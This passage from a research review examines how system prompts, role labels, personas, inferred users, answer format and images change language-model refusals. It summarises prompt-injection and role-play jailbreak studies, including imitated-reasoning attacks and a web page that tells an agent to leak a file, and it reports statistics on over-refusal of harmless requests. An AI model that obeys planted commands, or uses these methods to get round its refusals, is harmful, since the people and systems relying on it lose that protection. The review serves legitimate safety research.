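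| System prompt | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 13.2 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| One line | 63.0 | 12.4 | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| PsychoSafe | 78.5 | 24.0 | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Compared with no prompt, the long prompt raised sensitivity slightly, but 450 requests are too few to establish that the increase is real. The one-line prompt, which doesn't mention safety, did equally well on that measure. The long prompt also lowered the criterion for refusing, and over-refusal nearly doubled despite the instruction about educational questions.

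Whether the long prompt is worth using depends on how often users make harmful requests and how bad each kind of error is. Compared with no prompt, it leads to 19.5 more refusals per 100 harmful requests and 10.8 more per 100 harmless ones. If a harmful answer and a needless refusal are equally bad, the prompt is better only where more than 36% of requests are harmful. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 5%. These figures apply to borderline requests, because XSTest's harmless questions are chosen to look suspicious. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise suggest choosing a criterion based on how bad each error is relative to the other.

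A similar pattern appears in decisions about whether to act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, shifting the criterion by changing the weights raised accuracy in models that had been too reluctant to act and lowered it in models that had been too ready to act. A safety prompt that helped one model may therefore hurt its successor if the developer has trained the successor to refuse more.

Models that take images show the same trade-off, though the gains can be smaller. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would refuse a request and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. Safety reminders in the system prompt raised that probability for both harmful and harmless requests, without necessarily widening the gap between them. When the model wrote full answers to one set of requests, the best reminder raised the share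 of harmful requests the model blocked from 30% to 52% and lowered the share of harmless requests it answered from 96% to 92%. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent gains from safety prompts, with over-refusal as high as 43.7% in one test of Qwen3-VL.

### Prompts that improved the separation

Zheng and colleagues got a better result by optimising the prompt itself. Their method, directed representation optimization (DRO), starts from an ordinary safety prompt, turns its words into the vectors that the model receives as input, and trains those vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The aim is to move harmful requests along the refusal direction and harmless ones against it. Let *f* be a linear score of the hidden state that rises with the chance of refusal, $x_0$ the state with the original prompt and $x_\theta$ the state with the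 trained one. The main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr), \qquad \Delta = f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)$$

where *l* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low when Δ is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. A second term does the same for a harm score, and a third discourages changes to the rest of the hidden state, which would spoil the model's ordinary answers.

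The researchers trained on their 200 "How to" questions and tested on other sets. Averaged over the eight models, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 10.3% with the original safety prompt to 1.4% on one set, and from 9.8% to 1.6% on another. The share of new harmless questions refused also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. A change in the criterion alone can't explain these results, because both kinds of error fell. The quality of ordinary answers held steady, with a win rate against a reference model of 63.5%, compared with 62.5% before.

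Training without the refusal term in the loss produced a prompt hardly better than the original (7.8% and 10.0% of harmful requests answered on the two sets), even though the harm term still pushed harmful and harmless requests apart. Training without the harm term worked about as well as the full method. So *d'*, which depends only on what a model refuses, can rise without the model getting better at recognising harm, because its refusals can follow its existing representation of harm more closely.

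The improved prompt can't be written down as words. When Zheng and colleagues looked for the words nearest to the trained vectors, they got almost exactly the prompt they had started from. An operator who can only send text to a model therefore can't use the improved version. The new harmless questions were also built in the same way as the training questions, so the test provides little evidence about harmless requests that look dangerous.

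Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next token. Their method compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt, and uses the difference to adjust the probability of refusing. Across five sets of requests, it lowered refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. An operator who can only edit the prompt can't use this method either, because it changes how the software picks each token.

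A system prompt in ordinary text may work better when it points the model to something it would otherwise overlook. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies requests whose harm appears only when a model combines scattered pieces of information. Asking the models in the system prompt to consider the potential harm of the combined information made all three tested models substantially safer. The prompt's effect on 100 harmless but sensitive requests differed between models, so operators would still have to measure over-refusal on the model they use.

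## Does refusal depend on who the model takes to be speaking?

A safety prompt has special authority only if the model treats it as coming from the developer. The chat template labels each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, but a model may infer the source from other cues. Refusal could also depend on the persona the model adopts and on the kind of person it takes the user to be. Any of these can change while the request stays the same.

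### Role labels and writing style

Developers train chat models to rank text by its role. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use text from a tool, such as a fetched web page, as information without following any instructions in it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in low-ranked text and the model obeys them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) attribute this to "role confusion", in which models infer the source of a text more from its style than from its role label.

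In their first test, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of a set of harmful requests, whether the requests came alone or with standard attacks. The researchers then added text under the user label that imitated the model's own reasoning. With this text, the two open-weight gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80% of the requests, and three GPT-5 models with 17 to 52%. Absurd justifications in the imitated reasoning worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another language model reworded the imitation, keeping the argument but dropping phrases typical of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

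Rewording is an intervention, so the wording clearly affects refusal. To test whether it does so by changing the role that the model represents, Ye and colleagues built a role probe to measure that role. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a linear classifier to identify the label from a token's hidden state. Because the passages were identical across labels, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

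The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct labels, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages. The reasoning still scored 83% without any labels, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation under the user label. In that last case, its probability of being user text was only 2%. The pattern was the same in 200 real conversations across four models, where user messages under the tool label got a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

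These results show that style moves the hidden state along the probe's directions much further than the label does. The model may still encode the label, however. The probe was trained on neutral web text, so its training didn't require separating the effect of style from that of the label. A probe trained on text of many styles under randomly assigned labels might still recover the label.

The probe results may also explain why system prompts lose authority as they get longer. The probe scored tokens as less like system text the further they were from the start of the input, and inserting system labels did not change this.

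Probe scores also predicted which attacks would succeed. Across 626 attempts, half with the imitation reasoning and half with its reworded version, attacks succeeded 9% of the time when the added text scored as least like reasoning and 90% when it scored as most like it. In a second experiment, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) had to summarise a web page containing a command to leak a file. The command stayed the same, but the surrounding text attributed it to different sources. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored as least like user text and 70% when it scored as most like it.

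Both results are correlations, and the second is about obeying a planted command, not refusing a harmful request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports an exploratory test of a similar probe for system-like text on a Qwen and a Gemma model, with AUROC values of 0.63 to 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Does the represented role drive the behaviour?

Mogford, a professional AI red-teamer, repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction. But the replication raised doubts about whether the probe has any influence on what it detects.

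To test this, Mogford steered the hidden state along the probe's reasoning direction for 16 harmful questions without changing the text. The attack success rate barely changed. Steering along the difference between successful and refused attacks, a direction chosen to change compliance, also had little effect, so the steering was too weak to be informative. Mogford also tried patching, overwriting the hidden states of the imitation reasoning with those of the reworded version. This cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much, so the patch was too disruptive to test this.

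Two other observations made Mogford lean towards seeing the probe as a thermometer, which measures something without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' hidden states lay outside the probe's role directions, and the probe no longer predicted success among texts of the same style.

One of the original paper's authors replied that the probe was meant to measure the role, not to identify the direction that drives behaviour. The author considers the web-page experiment, which varied only the claimed source of the command, to be better causal evidence. Any other explanation would need a factor that changes with real role labels, responds to false claims about the source and affects obedience. Such a factor would be hard to distinguish from the role itself.

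That argument has a gap, because attributing a command to the user could make the command look like user text and independently make the model more likely to obey, for instance by drawing attention to the command.

A later steering experiment on the same model closed part of this gap. The steering vector was the average difference between the hidden states of a planted command attributed to the user and the same command attributed to a tool. Adding it to tool-attributed commands raised their success rate from almost zero to almost 80%, far more than random vectors did. Subtracting it from user-attributed commands lowered their success rate to almost zero.

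This causal evidence favours the theory, but the vector includes everything that differs between the two attributions, which may be more than the role. The experiment also does not test imitation reasoning, the case in which Ye and colleagues saw refusals disappear.

### The same claim under another label

Role labels do have some effect of their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false step in a model's reasoning, such as a wrong product in an arithmetic problem, and asked the model to check it. In other conditions, they also repeated the false step verbatim in a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory. The table shows the percentage of 30 problems in which the model explicitly rejected the false step.

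| Model and task | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool response | System memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

At least one outside label raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The other two, including gpt-oss-20b in the table, already had high rates.

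Besides the label, the conditions differed in how many times the model saw the false step. It appeared once in the first condition, while the others added a second, separate copy. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this copy in Qwen2.5 72B by marking it off with brackets or with tags that named no role. That produced part of the gain, and the role label added more. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the label mainly affected whether they pointed it out.

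The experiment is causal, but it tests error checking rather than refusal. Its results are compatible with the probe results if labels matter most when a text has little distinctive style. A bare arithmetic claim could come from anyone, whereas the imitation reasoning was written to sound like the model.

### The persona the model adopts

Telling a model to adopt a persona also changes how often it refuses. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found significant differences in refusal rates between personas in almost every model and dataset. Sometimes the model was refusing to adopt the persona itself, such as one with a fascist ideology, so those refusals are weak evidence about how it treats harmful requests.

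Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied what happens inside a model when role-play overturns a refusal. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average refusal rates on harmful requests fell from between 41.0 and 99.4% in plain chat to between 0 and 10.4% in role-play. The researchers paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. At a given position, let *r* be the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and benign requests in plain chat, and δ the same difference in role-play. They then computed

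$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

A value of 1 means the difference along the plain-chat direction is as strong as before, and 0 means none of it remains.

In the later layers of three models, when role-play overturned a refusal, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused in role-play, ρ at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The harm therefore stayed readable at the request, while the signal associated with refusal weakened where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues had distinguished the same two positions.

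This part of the evidence is correlational, and some of the gap between the positions comes from the setup. Part of the role-play text came after the request, so it couldn't affect the hidden states at the request. In the Llama and Qwen models, the role-play condition also lacked the plain condition's one-line system prompt. Gemma 2 had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern (0.80 and 0.11), so the missing prompt can't be the whole explanation.

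The causal evidence comes from editing the states at the opening tokens. Adding back the part of the difference that role-play had removed restored refusal, up to 100% in the best settings, although the researchers built and tested this edit on the same requests. On new requests, they shifted the states towards the average for role-play text missing one component. These shifts raised refusals in all four models, by 7 to 75 points, when the text contained no persona description.

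However, one of the edits raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. The edits seem to have lowered the threshold for refusing rather than restored the models' ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

The persona description itself raised harmful answers by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 38.4 and 53.7 for two other components of the text. But the researchers added it to text that already overturned many refusals, so there were fewer left for it to overturn.

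*HARC* reports a similar pattern for a well-known persona prompt, which lowered the refusal projection and left the harm projection intact. Both projections rose while the model was answering, but too late to stop the answers. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request instead pushed the harm projection below zero and raised the refusal projection, and one that hides the request in code lowered both.

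### Steering the persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, asked at which layers a persona affects refusal. They computed a direction for a "compliant" persona at the decision position as the mean hidden state under system prompts that ask for full and direct answers, minus the mean under prompts that ask for evasion. They added this direction at layer 20 of two models as they processed 313 harmful requests, and combined it with other interventions. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

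| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Same, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Same, with persona ablated at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, with persona ablated at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, with persona ablated at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
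| Same, with persona ablated at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Adding the refusal direction helped restore refusal at layer 22 but not at layer 14, and ablating the persona direction helped only from layer 20 on. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona stops the late layers from expressing it.

Much of this pattern could reflect the persona being added at layer 20. Ablation at layer 18 comes before the persona is added, so it can't remove the persona, and ablation at layer 20 cancels it immediately. The refusal direction was also added before the persona, at layer 14. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Ablation at layer 22 still restored most of Llama's refusals, but ablation at layer 24 restored only about half, perhaps because the persona's effect had spread to other directions.

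The steering suppressed refusal but often failed to produce a harmful answer. In Llama, 42.2% of replies counted as harmful, and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. When refusal was also added at layer 14, 95.8% counted as harmful, but a second automated judge gave those replies an average score of only 0.01 for harmful information, on a scale from 0 to 3. This combination probably disrupted the text more than it elicited harmful answers.

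The direction may also represent something narrower than a persona. Several of the evasive system prompts explicitly told the model to refuse, so the contrast partly encodes an instruction about refusing. Zhong and Li argue that the direction doesn't just cancel refusal, because its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long enough vector can cancel a lot of refusal even at a small cosine.

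A model steered towards a persona can also behave differently from one prompted with the same persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same personality traits in both ways. When a system prompt made Llama 3.1 8B highly conscientious and agreeable, 3.8% of its replies to safety test requests were unsafe, close to the 3.3% without any persona. When the researchers steered it towards the same traits, 81.8% were unsafe. Prompting was more dangerous in Gemma 3 27B, where 31.6% of replies across all personas were unsafe, compared with 10.8% for steering.

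Hidden states from two ways of prompting a persona had cosines of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other, compared with only 0.11 to 0.20 for steering. In Llama, the conscientiousness direction pointed away from refusal, which may explain part of the result. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence refusal, but it poorly predicts how a prompted persona will behave. The descriptions of prompted personas were more informative. Li and colleagues found that personas ranked similarly by danger in all four models (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96), with low conscientiousness among the riskiest traits.

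### The user the model infers

A model may also refuse one user and answer another. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this in *Who's asking?*, mainly in Llama 2 13B. They had another language model rewrite harmful requests to sound less suspicious, and Llama answered 39 of 100 such requests when the prompt contained nothing else. They then changed the apparent user, either by putting first-person statements before the request or by steering Llama along directions for the user's traits.

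Statements that made the user sound selfish or unlawful mostly led the model to answer less often. Favourable statements seldom raised the answer rate, and curiosity was the only virtue tested that raised it significantly. The statements also tended to increase refusals of harmless requests, so adding any description of the user may have made the model more cautious.

Steering had larger effects, mainly on the harmful requests. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user at layer 13 raised the answer rate from 39% to about 52%. Subtracting a refusal direction raised it only to about 42%, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that changing who the model takes the user to be works better than changing refusal directly. They built their refusal direction from yes-or-no questions about refusing, and their conclusion depends on that choice. Arditi and colleagues built a refusal direction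 from harmful and harmless requests and got much stronger effects.

To see how the model interpreted the requests, the researchers inserted hidden states from a request into a separate prompt about the user's motives and had the model complete it. The model was more likely to describe the motives as good after they subtracted the selfish direction than after they added it. It explained one request for misinformation as material for a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking. If this charitable reading lowers refusal, the model's view of the user affects refusal differently from role-play, where harm can still be detected at the request.

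The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive. Steering changed both the answers and the descriptions of motives, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other. A vector about selfishness could change the model's words for motives without changing how it represents the request. The selfish-user direction also had a cosine of 0.88 with the researchers' own refusal direction, so subtracting it may have largely amounted to steering against refusal. Measuring the harm projection at the request for different apparent users would help separate these possibilities.

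## Why are some questions refused as prose but answered as multiple choice?

A persona or a guess about who is asking might give a model some reason to treat a request differently, but the answer format gives it much less. A question has the same subject whether the model must explain the answer or pick it from a list, so format is a fairly clean example of incidental context. Format also matters for measurement, because many safety tests are multiple choice. *Fake Alignment* (2023) reported early on that common models averaged 94.94% on open-ended safety tests but only 78.3% on multiple-choice ones, although the two kinds of test used different questions.

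### The same questions in two forms

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares prose and multiple-choice questions using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Its version has 3,668 four-option questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make a prose version, the researchers deleted the options and reworded 830 questions to stand alone. The same method would turn a harmless question like "Which of the following gases makes up most of the air?" into "What gas makes up most of the air?"

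The researchers gave the prose and multiple-choice versions of the questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Llama answered each prose question ten times and Qwen eight times, and the researchers searched the replies for refusal phrases such as "I can't". For multiple choice, they looked only at the most probable first token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

When answering in prose, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen 1.3%. In multiple choice, refusals almost disappeared, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its prose attempts. The models picked the right letter about as often for questions they had refused in prose as for those they never refused, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusals.

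The two formats differed in their system prompts as well as in the options. The multiple-choice prompt described the model as an exam assistant and told it to output only a letter, while the prose prompt asked a "knowledgeable assistant" to answer as accurately as possible.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates the next token from an intermediate hidden state, to find the layer at which each model's prediction settled on a letter or a refusal. A model normally predicts the next token only after its last layer, by normalising the hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this final step directly to earlier layers. This can fail because earlier layers may represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers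 with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two models the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers.

Belrose and colleagues therefore added a learned correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ form the correction, LN is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the vocabulary matrix. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the correction so that these probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's output and not the right answer, training doesn't push the lens to add facts that the model lacks. In one small model, the directions that most influenced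 the lens also tended to have the most influence on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

In multiple choice, the lens's probability for the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the question in prose. To track refusal in Llama, the researchers used the token "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. In prose, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and it rose higher for questions Llama usually refused. In multiple choice, it stayed near zero at every layer.

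The jump to a letter fits the findings of Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They patched hidden states between copies of a question that had the correct answer in different positions. A few middle layers determined which letter the model chose, and a small number of attention heads in later layers then raised that letter's probability.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* concludes that this quick choice of a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal. The flat line for "I" is weak evidence for that, because the researchers trained a separate lens on multiple-choice prompts, where the final output is nearly always a letter. This training pushes the lens to give "I" a low probability at every layer, whatever else the hidden state contains. If a refusal signal formed at layer 12 and later layers overrode it, the lens might not show it. The timing of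 the correct letter is more trustworthy, because the lens can't predict that letter until the hidden state carries information about it.

### Distance from the refusal direction

As a separate check, the researchers computed the refusal direction from requests in another dataset, BeaverTails, and measured its cosine similarity with Llama's layer 11 hidden states at the end-of-turn marker.

| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine with refusal direction |
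|---|---|
| Harmful reference requests | 0.34 |
| WMDP questions usually refused in prose, as prose | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless requests | 0.03 |

On a scale where harmless requests are at 0% and harmful ones at 100%, the prose questions are at about 27% and their multiple-choice versions at about 2%. In prose, the cosine was higher for questions that Llama refused more often, but this pattern disappeared in multiple choice.

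This looks like drift along the refusal direction, but that direction comes from ordinary requests and may capture refusal less well in multiple-choice prompts. Removing it from multiple-choice prompts barely changed the probability of the correct letter, so it doesn't carry the answer. Adding the direction to those prompts to see whether refusal returns would be a more useful test, but the paper doesn't report one. In Qwen, the cosines for both forms were close to zero, with only 67 refused questions to compare, and the researchers call that result suggestive.

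The order of the layers is a problem for the paper's explanation. The hidden state at layer 11 can't depend on what happens at layers 15 to 18, so choosing a letter can't lower the cosine at layer 11. Something in the prompt must weaken the refusal signal, or rotate it away from the measured direction, before the model chooses a letter.

### Removing the heads that promote a letter

To test a later stage causally, the researchers scored each attention head by how much its output directly favoured the four answer letters, averaged over questions that the model answered correctly. In Llama, the top heads were in roughly the last eight of its 32 layers. The researchers then ablated these heads on new multiple-choice questions that Llama answered correctly but usually refused in prose, replacing the heads' output with zero or with an average from prose questions.

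Ablating the top ten heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from about 0.007 to 0.05. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little.

Even after this rise, the probability of a refusal was only one in twenty. Some or all of the rise could also have come from weakening the letters, since next-token probabilities add up to 1 and lowering some raises the others. The probability of "I" relative to the correct letter grew about eightfold, as it would if the ablation lowered the letter's score before the softmax by 2.1 and left the score for "I" unchanged. Ablating random heads doesn't rule this out, because those heads don't favour letters. The experiment shows that the ablated heads help the letter outscore a refusal at the end of the computation, but not that they stop a refusal from forming.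 The score for "I" itself would be better evidence of whether they do.

The effect also depended on the model and the system prompt. In Qwen, the letter was much harder to displace, and the refusal tokens stayed near zero. The paper reports that refusal also did not return under the system prompt that required a letter.

### The instruction that triggers the change

Changing the prompt gives the clearest evidence about the cause. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in prose but answered correctly in multiple choice, and included the four options in every prompt. When they added only a cue to answer, the probability of "I" was still about 0.5. Adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. When they also told the model to reply with only a letter, the probability of "I" dropped to about 0.05, and that of the correct letter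 rose to about 0.75.

Three wordings of the instruction gave similar results. Putting it in the system prompt rather than the user's message made no detectable difference, even though the system prompt ranks higher. In a test with 40 questions, Qwen also committed to a letter only when the instruction was present.

So most of the drop in refusals comes from the instruction, and a list of options isn't enough on its own. One reason may be that the instruction leaves the model no permitted way to refuse. One of the three wordings forbids explanations and any other text, so a model that refuses in words disobeys it. Tool calls also have a fixed form, but they change much else about the task.

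If models answer because multiple choice leaves no place for a refusal, they should refuse more often when the format includes one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmful requests in 14 models in *When Choices Become Risks*. With an explicit option to refuse, several of the more capable models refused much more often and gave far fewer harmful answers, often almost none. Those models could evidently still identify requests they should refuse.

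### Does a letter give away less?

A lower refusal rate on multiple-choice questions may be partly appropriate, because a letter discloses less than prose. Someone who supplies four options already has the right answer among them, and the letter adds at most two bits of information. A prose reply can add explanations and practical details that the user didn't have.

OpenAI has built a similar idea into its safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that judges the safety of the reply instead of classifying the request as acceptable or not. It gives each reply the reward

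$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it complies with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. For requests about wrongdoing, the policy asks whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. By that standard, a model could be right to pick a letter and also right to decline to elaborate.

The choice of questions strengthens the objection. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* from knowledge that is a precursor to, close to or a component of dangerous knowledge, and deliberately removed sensitive information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call the knowledge in its biology questions "biothreat-related yet harmless". Some of Llama's prose refusals may therefore have been over-refusals. If so, the instruction to answer with a letter removed mistakes. The comparison of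 refusal rates didn't separate harmful questions from harmless ones, so it can't show whether the format changed how well the model tells them apart or only how readily it refuses.

The finding about the letter instruction doesn't settle the matter either. If Llama refused less because a letter reveals little, the instruction would still trigger the drop in refusals, since without it the model could write a full explanation.

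Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence against the objection, because they did not count bare letters as harmful answers. The models they tested still gave substantive harmful answers more often when the request required a choice, so the format can reduce refusals even when the reply discloses a lot. An answer that discloses little can also still be unacceptable. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse a user who clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

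A fairer comparison would have the model disclose about the same amount in both conditions, for example by asking for a single letter in one and a single word, without options, in the other. If Llama refused the one-word version as often as the full-prose version, the small amount disclosed couldn't explain why it answers with a letter.

### What multiple-choice safety scores measure

Answer format affects other safety scores too, sometimes by more than the software around a model does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, both directly and through three agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. The first scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. The second has another copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, splits the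 question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. The main experiment had 60,112 scored answers on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and refusal. On average, the first two scaffolds each lowered the safety score by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

A smaller experiment gave five of the models matched questions in both answer formats. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

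| Test | Multiple choice | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in prose than in multiple choice, while the knowledge score was lower. The model that resisted sycophancy most often was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57.1%) but Opus 4.6 in prose (75.0%).

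*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites these shifts as related evidence, but Gringras's format experiment had no refusal questions. Gringras also scored the two formats differently, extracting the chosen option in one and having a model judge the answers in the other, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

Scaffold effects are small on average but can be large for individual models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the map-reduce effect may be due to format, because splitting up a question usually removed the answer options from the parts. Putting the options back recovered 40 to 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in Llama 4.

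The main experiment's refusal test used only prose. Map-reduce raised the score on that test by 8.4 points and reduced refusals of harmless requests by 13.7 points. Three quarters of the requests were harmless, so if both figures cover the same answers, refusals of harmful requests must also have fallen, by roughly 7 points. The score combines both kinds of request, so it can improve even when the model answers more harmful ones.

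Li and colleagues intended WMDP scores to measure hazardous knowledge. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe. The scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues made a more robust subset of the biology questions to reduce this problem.

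The multiple-choice score is still useful for estimating what a model could reveal if its refusals failed. Measuring how often it would refuse requires a separate test in which it can refuse, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* recommends reporting open-ended results alongside multiple-choice ones.

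## Does adding an image change whether a model refuses?

A blank image changes neither the request nor the permitted answer, so it is an even cleaner test of incidental context than an instruction to answer with a single letter, which restricts what the model is allowed to say.

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred or a few thousand vectors, called image tokens, which the language model processes in the same sequence as the words. Most such models inherit their refusals from a text-only chat model and get little safety training with images. Early studies found that images weaken refusal, but more recent work found that blank images strengthen it in about as many models as they weaken it.

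### A shift towards the harmless side

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause of the weakening inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They made text-only versions of requests that came with an image by replacing the image with a caption, which kept the content about the same. On the text-only versions, a linear classifier using the hidden state at the last token distinguished safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy. A classifier trained and tested on the image versions was only about 65% accurate. Applied to the image versions, the text-trained classifier labelled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones.

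To measure the shift, they computed two vectors at each layer:

$$s = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad m = x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}$$

The vector *s* comes from text-only requests and points from unsafe to safe, the reverse of a harm direction. The vector *m* is the change in the hidden state when an image replaces its caption. The average *m* had a cosine similarity with *s* above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also gave a positive cosine, and Zou and colleagues concluded that part of the shift comes from having an image at all.

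The link between the shift and the failures is only a correlation across four groups of requests, and the researchers defined two of those groups by whether the model refused. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how far the state moved.

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along *s* and keeps the rest, which should carry what the picture shows:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

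After this step, the state has the same projection on *s* as the captioned version of the request. The correction can therefore restore only as much caution as the caption would produce, and it restores none if the caption misses the harmful detail in the picture.

ShiftDC lowered the share of harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B did not refuse from 69.3% to 39.7% when the image contained harmful text, and from 45.4% to 38.0% when it was a generated picture. The text-only rate was 49.2%, so generated pictures had not weakened this model's refusals even without ShiftDC. The same was true of two of the other four models. Scores on ordinary visual tests barely changed, but the questions in those tests are nothing like ones a model would refuse, so they can't show whether ShiftDC makes models refuse harmless requests that sound risky.

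Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, avoid the caption. They multiply each image token by a weight between 0 and 1 and search for the weights α that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \frac{f(\alpha)\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda\,\lVert f(\alpha) - f(1)\rVert$$

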